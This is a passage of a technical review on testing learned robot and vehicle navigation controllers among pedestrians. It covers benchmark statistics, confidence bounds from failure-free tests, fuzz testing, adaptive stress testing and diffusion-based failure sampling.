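Many learned controllers are tested in versions of CrowdNav, a simple two-dimensional simulator. Li and Garcke used a demanding version, CrowdNav++, which puts the robot and 20 simulated people in a 12 m by 12 m area. The robot is a disc of radius 0.2 m that moves at up to 1 m/s and detects people within 6 m. The people have radii of 0.3 to 0.5 m and top speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. They avoid each other using the ORCA rule but ignore the robot. A person who reaches a goal gets a new one, and each person also has a 50% chance of changing goals every second. An episode lasts at most 50 s.

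The table shows recent results from this benchmark and three other simulators. The intervals are calculated from the number of episodes using Wilson's formula.

| Controller | Test | Episodes | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmir and colleagues | 5 people, walled room | 10,000 | 4.5% hit a pedestrian | 4.1–4.9% |
| Malmir and colleagues | 10 people, walled room | 10,000 | 17.4% hit a pedestrian | 16.7–18.2% |
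| Wang and colleagues | replayed pedestrians | 2,155 | 3.7% hit a pedestrian | 3.0–4.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | 20 people, 10 of whom react | 250 | 2.8% collided | 1.4–5.7% |
| Li and Garcke | CrowdNav++ | 500 | 9.4% failed for any reason | 7.1–12.3% |

These rows can't be used to rank the controllers, because the crowds, robots and rules all differ. Malmir and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison with older work. SARL, a controller from 2019, has a published success rate of 100% with five pedestrians, against 93.4% for Malmir and colleagues' controller. But SARL's simulated robot could move in any direction and faced no walls, while theirs cannot sidestep or reverse, and hit a wall in 1.9% of episodes. SARL's test was harder in one respect, because its pedestrians could not see the robot.

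When tests are small, comparisons are uncertain even within one simulator. Shi and colleagues' controller had 7 collisions, while the best earlier one had 14. If two equally safe controllers had 21 collisions between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 19% of the time.

A collision rate also does not show who walked into whom. Malmir and colleagues recorded the moment before each contact. In trials with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%. The robot was in the pedestrian's field of view in 94%. Many pedestrians still walked into it because the simulated people steer around the robot but never slow down for it.

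Making the robot more cautious can increase collisions. Malmir and colleagues added a rule that stopped the robot whenever its estimated time to contact fell below 2 s. Collisions with ten pedestrians rose from 17.4% to 30.9%, and timeouts from 0.4% to 14.0%, because simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. With a threshold of 0.5 s, the rule prevented only 6 to 15% of collisions. These figures partly depend on the pedestrian model, and real people would probably do more to avoid a stopped robot.

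Some researchers classify collisions by who is to blame. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* calls a collision with a person active only if the robot was moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person was within a 90° zone extending 1.5 m in front of it. All other contact with people is passive, even if a moving robot hits someone beside it. The distinction also affects what the controller learns, because training deducts 50 points for an active collision, 9 for a timeout and 3.5 for a passive collision. A validator who uses such categories should also report the total number of contacts.

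### What a clean record proves

Suppose each encounter ends in failure with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Saying with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n means that a controller with a higher rate would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

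A test of 250 episodes without a collision therefore shows only that the collision rate is below about 1.2%. If each episode counts as one encounter, a robot that meets 200 people a day could still collide with two of them daily. A reported rate of 0.0% means little without the number of episodes, because 100 episodes without a collision would give an upper bound of 3%, while 1,000 would give 0.3%. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* reports 0.0% human collisions for one version of its controller but gives no episode count in its account of the experiments.

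In our encounter, the true failure probability is 2.3 in 100,000, so a test of 10,000 runs has about an 80% chance of showing no failures. The upper bound on the failure probability from such a result is 3 in 10,000, about 13 times the true rate, so an engineer could not conclude that contact is impossible.

Now suppose a regulator demands evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This takes about 30,000 clean runs. Our controller meets the requirement with a margin of more than four, yet it passes the test only about half the time, because the probability of no failure in 30,000 runs is 51%. The regulator can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures in a longer test:

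| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that our controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 51% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 71% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 83% |

All three tests give the same protection, since a controller that fails exactly once in 10,000 encounters passes each of them 5% of the time. However, the regulator has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. A team that repeats the clean-run test with new seeds until it passes weakens this protection. A controller right at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

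How long such tests take depends on the simulator. The one in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* computes up to 135,000 steps per second on a single consumer graphics card, with each step covering 0.15 s of simulated time. That is about 10,000 two-second encounters per second. At that speed, 30,000 runs take three seconds, and the three billion runs without a collision needed to show a collision rate below one in a billion would take three and a half days.

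Detailed simulators are far slower. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) completed 2,377 random tests in 12 hours in the driving simulator CARLA. At this rate, 30,000 runs would take six days and three billion would take about 1,700 years. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. But for fast simulators the harder problem is that the bound applies only to the simulated people, and nobody has a pedestrian model accurate enough to make a rate of one in a billion meaningful.

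### Why a grid of scenarios cannot cover a crowd

Random testing can miss a dangerous arrangement of people, but testing every arrangement is impractical because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of pedestrians. In two dimensions, each pedestrian has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. With ten values for each variable, there are 10⁴ starting situations for one pedestrian, 10⁸ for two, 10²⁰ for five, and 10⁸⁰ for the 20 people in CrowdNav++.

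At 10,000 encounters per second, simulating the whole grid takes one second for one pedestrian and about 300 million years for five. Treating the five people as interchangeable reduces the number of cases by a factor of only 120. The grid is also coarse, because ten positions across a 12 m area are more than a metre apart. The robot and pedestrian in our encounter touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. The grid also covers only how the encounter starts and leaves out what people might do afterwards.

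The 3/n bound is the same for one pedestrian as for twenty, because it applies to the average collision rate over random encounters rather than to each possible encounter. Monte Carlo testing therefore avoids the rapid growth in the number of cases to check as pedestrians are added, but it does not show whether the robot is safe in a situation that is rare in the pedestrian model and common on a particular street.

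### Choosing tests that are more likely to fail

As a compromise between random sampling and a full grid, a validator can choose each test based on the results of earlier ones. Adaptive random testing places new tests far from those the system has already passed. It relies on failures often lying close together, so that a test near one the system passed will probably pass too.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) combines this idea with a preference for hard cases. Finding the point farthest from all previous tests is hard when there are many variables, so the method builds each new test one variable at a time. It finds the variable with the widest untested gap and chooses a value in that gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values and repeats the process for the remaining variables. The method tries extreme values early,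 and the tester can redirect it to any region that seems more difficult.

Lin and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks, using networks that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz creates tests by modifying earlier ones, guided partly by how low the controller scored on them.

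| Task | Variables | Random | MDPFuzz | Spread-out, hard cases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 491.5 | 2,341.4 | 62.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 | 532.8 | 616.1 | 70.2 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 2 | 2,177.1 | 96.0 | 444.3 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 47 | 1,261.3 | 1,268.0 | 524.9 |

A controller's score can be a poor guide to failures. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the score doesn't indicate when a failure is near. On the hill, low scores surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found them quickly. Lin and colleagues had also guessed the difficult region there slightly wrong, which slowed their method. The advantage was smaller for the humanoid, where even two values for each of the 47 variables would give about 140 trillion combinations.

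The idea carries over to our encounter, although none of these tasks involves pedestrians. Suppose we spread tests evenly over values of the four accelerations from −0.8 to 0.8 m/s², or four standard deviations either way. About 3.7% of these combinations end in contact, so we would find a failure after about 27 tests, compared with 44,000 using random draws from the pedestrian model. Starting with the extremes would be faster still, since 3 of the 16 combinations of extreme values end in contact.

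The 3.7% figure is not a collision rate, because the tests don't account for how likely each movement is. The first failure the tests find may be very unlikely. For example, four successive accelerations of 0.8 m/s² towards the robot are about 20 billion times less likely than the most probable sequence that ends in contact.

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five guided methods on three tasks, giving each method 12 hours. The table shows the average number of distinct failures that some of the methods found over five repetitions.

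| Method | Hill car | Two-legged walker | Driving in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz (seeks varied failures) | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| CureFuzz (seeks unfamiliar situations) | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz (abandons repetitive tests early) | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on both simpler tasks, mostly because no time goes into selecting tests. Guidance helped more in CARLA, where tests are slow and 63 variables can change. Results there also varied widely between repetitions. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's count was more than half its average, so a single run does not reliably show how good a guided method is.

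A high failure count can also include many similar failures, so *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) proposes searching for probable failures and varied scenarios at the same time. When Kang and colleagues grouped failures in CARLA by how the car moved, the 291 from MDPFuzz formed only 2 groups, while the 157 from random testing formed about 6. Different methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, so a validator with a fixed budget may learn more from several methods than from a longer run of one.

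The tests also have to be passable, since a crowd can enclose a robot so tightly that no controller could escape. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable controller succeeded in the same test. This excludes impossible tests, but it also excludes tests that both controllers fail because of a shared weakness. For pedestrian safety, it would be better to keep the tests that both controllers fail and examine them separately.

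In CARLA, the same driving network failed 6.6% of random tests, 15.2% of the tests from MDPFuzz and 3.8% of those from SeqDivFuzz. Only the random-testing figure estimates a failure rate, and only for the situations the random generator produces.

### When the robot can leave the arena

Li and Garcke added walls to the benchmark to stop robots from succeeding by going around the crowd. They counted any boundary crossing as a collision and retrained all the learned controllers in the new setting with three seeds each.

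The third column of the table is recalculated to show roughly what the original success rates would have been if every exit had counted as a failure.

| Controller | No walls | No walls, exits counted as failures | Walls, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ (the benchmark's own network) | 87.0% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Diffusion network, one command at a time | 86.2% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Diffusion network, five commands planned | 90.6% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

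Recounting alone removes the lead of the network that plans five commands, but after retraining, that network leads the benchmark's own by 10.2 points. Li and Garcke report 11.7 in their text, but the averages in their results give 10.2. Retraining raised the five-command network's success rate by 12 points over the recount, compared with 1.5 and 3.6 points for the other two networks. The missing walls had therefore affected the training as well as the scores, because going around the crowd earned the same reward as passing through it.

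The corrected success rates still don't distinguish between kinds of failure. The best network failed in 15.3% of episodes, and these failures may include contact with people, contact with walls and timeouts. A safety claim about pedestrians requires a separate rate for contact with people.

Simulators can also make a controller look better by giving it information that a real robot would have to estimate. Malmir and colleagues add random errors of about 10 cm to the pedestrians' positions, but they calculate distances, velocities and times to contact from the exact simulated state. When they replaced the time to contact with a constant value meaning "no threat", the success rate with ten pedestrians fell from 78.8% to 41.7%. The controller therefore depends heavily on an input that is exact in the simulator but would contain errors on the street. A validator can check for this by repeating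 the test with realistic errors added to every input.

### Overfitting to the simulated pedestrians

A new seed changes where the simulated people start and where they go, but they still follow the same rule. Li and Garcke's network trained for about five weeks of simulated time among people who all used the ORCA collision-avoidance rule. A network can learn habits that work only around people who follow that rule, and new test episodes from the same simulator will not reveal them.

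Changing the pedestrian model can reveal a controller's weaknesses. The controller that Wang and colleagues trained among social-force pedestrians did badly among replayed pedestrians, and just as badly when a network trained on recorded walks moved the pedestrians. With that network, it hit a pedestrian in 21.8% of episodes and succeeded in 75.5%, compared with an 88.7% success rate among social-force pedestrians. The difference in success rate is far too large to be due to chance.

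The simulated pedestrians' shape also matters. A laser scanner near the ground detects two moving legs, but many simulators represent a person as a single disc. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* trained the same network on each representation and tested both versions on people with legs. Active collisions, which in these results include contact with fixed obstacles, ended 3.3% of episodes for the version trained on legs and 24.5% for the version trained on discs, a problem that tests with disc-shaped people would not have exposed.

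Researchers increasingly test controllers outside their training conditions. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains its controllers only on people who cross a circle, then tests them on three other traffic patterns with 30 people at three levels of responsiveness. This is a stronger test than using new random seeds because it changes where and how conflicts arise. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 96.93% success under training conditions in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, then vary the pedestrians' speeds, their avoidance rule and whether they walk in groups.

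To support a safety claim, the validator should set aside at least one pedestrian model that the developers never use for training or tuning, just as with test seeds. The validator should report the controller's collision rate with that model next to its rate with the model used in development, because averaging the two would hide the difference. Changing the pedestrian model can also change which controller looks better, as Tan and colleagues found for delay and travel time.

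## Searching for likely failures with adaptive stress testing

The guided searches above find failures faster than random testing does, but those failures may involve movements that hardly anyone would make. Adaptive stress testing (AST) takes the probability of each movement into account and searches for the most likely way for the system to fail. Engineers first used it to test aircraft collision-avoidance software. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the main journal article on the method, explains that nobody can eliminate every failure in surroundings as unpredictable as a road, so a validator also needs to know which failures are most likely.

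### The simulator, the adversary and the reward

In AST, an adversarial algorithm called the solver controls the robot's surroundings. It treats the simulator as a black box and needs only three functions from it.

- Initialise puts the robot and the pedestrians in their starting positions.
- Step applies one set of adversary actions, lets the robot respond, and returns the probability of those actions and whether a failure has occurred.
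- IsTerminal reports whether the episode has ended, either in failure or because time ran out.

Like Monte Carlo testing, AST needs no access to the network's weights, and it can test hand-written controllers too.

The adversary's actions replace everything random in the simulator. In tests with pedestrians, these actions are usually the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the robot's measurements of their positions and velocities. The search can therefore find failures that need a combination of causes, such as a pedestrian swerving slightly just when the robot's measurement of their position is wrong. Because nothing else is random, the same actions always produce the same episode, so a tester can replay any failure exactly.

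The solver learns from a reward. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), it has this form:

- R = 0 on reaching a failure
- R = log p(a) for each action a while the episode continues
- R = −α − β·d if time runs out without a failure

Here p(a) is the probability density of the action, and d measures how far the episode ended from a failure, for example the distance between robot and pedestrian. The constants α and β are large, so almost any failure scores higher than an episode without one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the steps are independent, the total for a failing episode is the logarithm of the probability density of the whole sequence. The most probable failure therefore has the highest score. The distance term helps at the beginning, when the solver has not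 yet caused any failures, by giving higher scores to attempts that came closer to one.

### The most probable failure in our encounter

In our encounter, the adversary chooses the pedestrian's four sideways accelerations. If the pedestrian walks straight, they end 1.5 m from the robot, and the adversary scores about −11,500 with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000. A drift of 0.8 m still misses but raises the score to about −10,700, which guides the solver toward larger drifts. Contact requires a drift of 0.934 m and removes the whole penalty.

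After that, only probability matters. The draws are normal with mean 0, so the most probable failing sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squared accelerations that still satisfies

0.875a₁ + 0.625a₂ + 0.375a₃ + 0.125a₄ = 0.934.

In the solution, each acceleration is proportional to its coefficient in this equation. The table compares this solution with two other ways to reach contact. The scores leave out a constant that is the same for every sequence.

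| Accelerations (m/s²) | Score, log p | Likelihood relative to the best failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.623, 0.445, 0.267, 0.089 | −8.3 | 1 |
| 0.467 in every step | −10.9 | 1/13 |
| 1.068, then 0 | −14.3 | 1/380 |

All three sequences prove that the robot can touch someone, but an engineer can learn most from the first about how contact would usually happen. The pedestrian starts drifting early and gently. After one second the pedestrian has shifted only 0.29 m, but is moving sideways at 0.53 m/s and would cover 88% of the required distance without accelerating further. The pedestrian is then still 3.1 m ahead, outside the map, which reaches 2.5 m. A longer sensing range or a controller that responds to sideways speed would therefore help more than harder braking at the last moment.

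The highest-scoring failure is also the mildest, because the two discs only just touch. This form of AST does not account for collision severity, so a tester who cares about injuries has to add severity to the definition of failure.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that every other failure is at most as likely as the most probable one. This does not bound the total probability of failure, because many failures that are each slightly less likely can add up to a larger risk. The most likely failing sequence we found is about 1/4,000 as likely as walking straight on, while the probability of contact is one in 44,000, and we cannot calculate the second number from the first alone. Estimating that probability from the failures found takes other methods, such as importance sampling.

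The most likely failure also depends on the pedestrian model. If the pedestrian draws one acceleration and keeps it for all four steps, as in the variation discussed earlier, the tapering sequence becomes impossible. The most probable failure is then a constant acceleration of 0.467 m/s², which is about 1/15 as likely as walking straight on. "Likely" in AST means likely under the model, so a search that models pedestrians badly will return the wrong failure without any sign of the error.

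### Tree search and reinforcement learning

Such simple algebra does not work when the controller reacts to pedestrians, so the solver has to learn by trial and error. Researchers have mostly used two kinds of solver.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the action sequences it has tried. At each branching point it either adds a new action or returns to one it has already tried. It picks the old action with the highest value of

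Q + c·√(log N / n),

where Q is the average score after that action, N the number of visits to the branching point, n the number of times the search has taken the action, and c a constant. The second term is large for neglected actions, so the search does not settle too early. After adding an action, the search finishes the episode with random actions and uses the result to update the scores along the path. A further rule limits how many actions can branch from each point, because accelerations can take infinitely many values.

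Deep reinforcement learning trains a second neural network as the adversary, the same way engineers train a controller. The network takes the current situation and returns the average and spread of the next action. It applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas tree search learns about each branch separately.

### The crosswalk study

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method, previously used on aircraft, to pedestrians and compared the two solvers. A simulated car approached a crosswalk at about 11 m/s while one or two people crossed at 1.4 m/s. At each step, the adversary controlled two accelerations and four measurement errors for each pedestrian. The system under test was the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule that keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Koren and colleagues adapted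 it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, but the adapted model ignored anyone still on the pavement.

| Pedestrians' start, from the middle of the car's lane | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | pedestrian |
| One, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | car |
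| Two, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | pedestrian |

Tree search and deep learning both found collisions in all three scenarios, and deep learning got better scores. Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43% as many. They also calculated the tree-search figures by averaging 100 runs and multiplying by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree-search run took an average of 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps in the three scenarios. Compared with a single run, deep learning needed about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but about 43 times as many in the second.

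The second scenario was easy because a pedestrian who walked straight across would be hit. The car reached the crosswalk after about 3.1 s, and the pedestrian reached the middle of the car's lane after 2.9 s. One ordinary simulation without disturbances would probably have exposed the problem. It was still the most useful of the three results because it suggested a fix: making the car look for people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it, and the designers could learn little from that.

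The study also replaced log p(a) in the reward with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how many standard deviations an action lies from the average. This substitute penalises one large deviation less than several small ones, which reverses the ranking in our encounter. The single burst of 1.068 m/s² would score −1.8 and the most probable failing sequence −3.8, so the solver would choose a failure that is 380 times less likely. A tester who wants the most probable failure should use the actual log-probability.

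### Searching for blame and variety

A search that counts every contact as a failure will often make a pedestrian walk into a stationary vehicle, and then keep finding the same collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changed the reward to address each problem.

To assign blame, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. RSS calculates minimum safe distances along the road and sideways from the two parties' speeds, reaction times and braking. Once the parties are too close in both directions, each must respond as prescribed, for instance by braking at or above a minimum rate. The modified search counted a collision only if the car had responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the time steps.

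They then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each trained adversary. Under the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. In a typical case, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. Under the modified reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the episode. In one collision, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

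The search received a bonus for variety when a new failure followed a different path from earlier ones. The test had two cars and two pedestrians, and a failure meant coming within 0.5 m. The search returned 25 failures under each reward.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
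| Car comes too close to the other car | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary search had missed two kinds of failure, both of which the car's designers could have fixed. The bonus has a drawback, however, because a search that rewards novelty no longer ranks failures by probability alone. The experiment also tested the two changes separately. The pedestrian still caused most failures in the varied set.

RSS transfers poorly to pavements. It needs agreed values for how hard each party can brake and how fast they react, and Corso, Du and colleagues warn that these values affect which failures the search finds. Traffic law gives such rules some basis on a road, but there is no comparable basis for deciding who should give way when a delivery robot meets someone looking at a phone. A validator can avoid the problem by searching once for all contacts and once for contacts that are the robot's fault under a stated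 rule, and reporting both sets of results.

### Searching over many starting positions

Each search in the crosswalk study covered a single starting arrangement. People can appear anywhere on a pavement, so running a separate search for each arrangement quickly becomes impractical. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained one adversary for a continuous range of starting conditions. They varied five quantities, including the car's distance (26 to 44 m) and the pedestrian's speed (0 to 2 m/s). The adversary was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier actions, and it received the starting conditions as input.

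For comparison, they split each of the five ranges in half, giving 32 regions, and ran the other solvers separately at the centre of each region. A score closer to zero means the failure needed smaller disturbances.

| Solver | Regions where it found a collision | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one run per region | 21 | −145.8 |
| Simple network, one per region | 29 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network, one per region | 30 | −125.5 |
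| One network for all starts, tested at the centres | 25 | −98.9 |
| One network for all starts, sampled across each region | 32 | −91.7 |

The last row is not a fair comparison with the first three, because that adversary could try many starts in each region and keep the best. At the centres alone, it found collisions in fewer regions than the separately trained networks did. But the failures it found were better, and the best one did not start at any of the 32 centres, so a search over a grid of fixed starts would have missed it. A finer grid, with each range divided into three parts, would have required 243 separate searches and would still have been coarse.

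Another solver found collisions in all 11 regions where tree search found none, so a validator who had used only tree search would have had no grounds for calling those regions safe.

### Virtual workers around industrial robots

The closest use of the method to robots among people is in factories. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) used tree search to control a virtual worker near a robot arm protected by fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They dropped the probability term from the reward because they wanted to find hazards however unlikely they were. That suits a factory, where safety standards require an analysis of workers' errors as well as normal work. But without that term, the search does not separate plausible mistakes from bizarre ones, so a person has to judge each result.

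They followed this with *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), which covers six simulated workplaces. Colleagues who had not worked on the method designed each one with a hidden safety flaw. In one, a pressure mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of it, but the mat was too narrow, so a worker could step round it and reach behind the fence. At each of eight steps, the virtual worker combined one of six ways of walking with one of six postures. This gives nearly three trillion possible sequences, of which each search could try 320.

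Tree search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs, and random search missed it in 7. Tree search was also faster in every workplace. It needed 15 to 132 attempts on average, depending on the workplace, compared with 29 to 203 for random search. Its one miss was at the narrow mat, where it kept returning to a collision too weak to count as dangerous instead of searching for a worse one.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, replaced probability with a simpler measure of plausibility. They counted the basic errors, such as skipping a step or swapping two, that separated a worker's behaviour from the normal routine. The worker shared a task with a robot arm and a mobile robot. Excluding impossible routines, such as putting down a part before picking it up, reduced 4,096 sequences to 266. With 500 simulations,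 their best search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, against 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, the guided search had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2), although the hazards it found were closer to the normal routine.

Counting errors in this way could also help on pavements, where reliable probabilities for unusual behaviour are hard to get. AST requires a probability model for every agent in the scene. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States* (2023) identifies this as a difficulty and uses critical states to guide its search instead. However, factory robots mostly repeat fixed programs, and none of these experiments tested a neural controller.

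### A neural controller that sees images

Julian and colleagues tested a neural network controller that steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using images from a camera on the wing. They defined failure as straying more than 10 m from the centre line. In 400 random simulations without image disturbances, the aircraft ended within about 1 m of the line every time.

An adversary that can change every pixel has too many choices for an ordinary search. Julian and colleagues therefore reduced the adversary's choices from 128 per image to one, a limit on how much any pixel could change. A network verification tool then calculated which changes within that limit would shift the steering command furthest.

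Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The search found no failure when pixel changes were limited to 0.027, but with a limit of 0.028 it found changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. A comparison method tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and kept the most effective one. With that method, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m, even with a limit of 0.035.

At 0.035, the search found that the aircraft had to swing right and then sharply left to fail, crossing the centre line in a gap between the painted dashes, where the network was most easily pushed into error. Pushing the steering the same way throughout was not enough. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge. Checking images one at a time would not have revealed this failure, because it depends on how each steering error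 changes the next image.

The probability in this study depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so a carefully calculated pattern counts as no less likely than random camera noise of the same size. The result therefore shows that the controller is fragile, but not how often a real camera would make it fail. The network also had only 32 hidden units, and the study included no pedestrians.

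### Sampling many failures instead of one

One remedy for a search that keeps finding similar failures is a bonus for variety. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more direct remedy, drawing failures at random in proportion to their probability. The method, DiFS, generates disturbance sequences with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples step by step and is best known for generating images.

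1. Simulate random sequences and record how close each came to failure.
2. Keep the closest fraction, for example half, and train the diffusion model on them, with the closeness as an input.
3. Ask the model for new sequences at closeness levels between the current threshold and failure, and simulate those.
4. Tighten the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure.

One of the test problems has a failure probability of 3.5 in 100,000, close to that of our encounter. Keeping the better half of the samples each round would take about 15 rounds to reach failures that rare. DiFS took about four, because the model can generate sequences closer to failure than most of those it was trained on. After those rounds, about 90% of the sequences it generated led to failure.

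To compare DiFS with AST, Delecki and colleagues ran very long random tests to collect 1,000 true failures for each problem. For the lunar lander, this took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Coverage in the table is the share of true failures that had at least one generated sample nearby.

| System | Method | Samples that failed | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
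| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

AST nearly always made the lander fail, but almost always in the same way, partly because it is designed to look for a single best failure. The jet result is more worrying because the standard deviation of AST's failure rate over five repetitions was 49 percentage points. This is possible only if AST caused failures nearly every time in some repetitions and almost never in others. In the latter, a tester would have seen almost no failures, even though the system fails in about one of every 9,000 random runs.

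Delecki and colleagues developed DiFS themselves and used a standard solver for AST, so a better-tuned AST might narrow the gap. All their controllers were hand-written.

### A commercial trucking planner

Nearly all of these searches tested simple controllers that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead applied AST and DiFS to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics funded the work, and three of its employees are co-authors. The planner, which is largely not neural, chooses a path using a hierarchy of rules, refines it with numerical optimisation, and has separate safety overrides.

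In the main test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a motorway. The adversary controlled only the error in the truck's measurement of the other vehicle's position. The error along the road had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance.

| Method | Episodes | Ended in collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
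| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

These figures come from trained adversaries, and training took another 1,000 episodes for each method. Even with training included, both methods found collisions using fewer simulations than the random test, which found none. The crosswalk studies relied on the Intelligent Driver Model, which crashed in 40.1% of random episodes in the same scenario. The trucking result is therefore much stronger evidence than the crosswalk studies that AST can find faults in a good controller.

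The 94.6% measures how well AST's adversary had learned to cause collisions, and it would be high for any system with a weakness that the adversary could exploit repeatedly. It does not estimate how often collisions occur under this noise model. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 random episodes without a collision put that rate below about 0.15%.

AST's failures were also far less probable than those from DiFS, whose disturbances were about as likely as ordinary random noise. One reason is the penalty α, which competes with the probability term. In Warner and colleagues' preliminary trials with α = 1,000, the adversary caused collisions in 72% of episodes, with an average log-probability of −2,124. Raising α to 10,000 increased the collision rate to 96% but lowered the average log-probability to −5,360. The adversary also added unnecessary errors. To cause a collision, it had to make the truck perceive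 the other vehicle too far to the left, but it first shifted the perceived position to the right.

Warner and colleagues describe the failures from DiFS as more varied too. That fits the earlier experiments, but there were only nine collisions, and the detailed pattern analysis used only AST's failures. They calculated that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine and that the planner was at fault in the other five.

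The preliminary trials also show how easily a search can go wrong. With the same truck, AST caused collisions in 96% of episodes at a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.001 and at 0.00005. A team with slightly worse settings might have seen no collisions and taken that as evidence that the truck was safe, even though a badly tuned search can miss failures.

### Neural controllers among pedestrians

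No published study seems to have used AST to test a neural controller among pedestrians. The crosswalk studies tested a hand-written driving controller around pedestrians, and the taxiway study tested a neural controller with no people present. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies diffusion-based sampling to a car at an intersection, where the other road user is also a vehicle. The search with human-like pedestrians described earlier varied the car's arrival time and also tested conventional driving software.

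Research on learned crowd navigation has mostly varied pedestrian behavior at random instead of searching for likely failures. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) adds increasing noise to pedestrians who follow the ORCA rule and measures the robot's success over 500 trials. This test shows how performance declines as people become less predictable, but it doesn't identify which movement is most likely to cause a collision. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses an adversarial search to test other kinds of learned agents and warns that plain random testing can miss their failures entirely.

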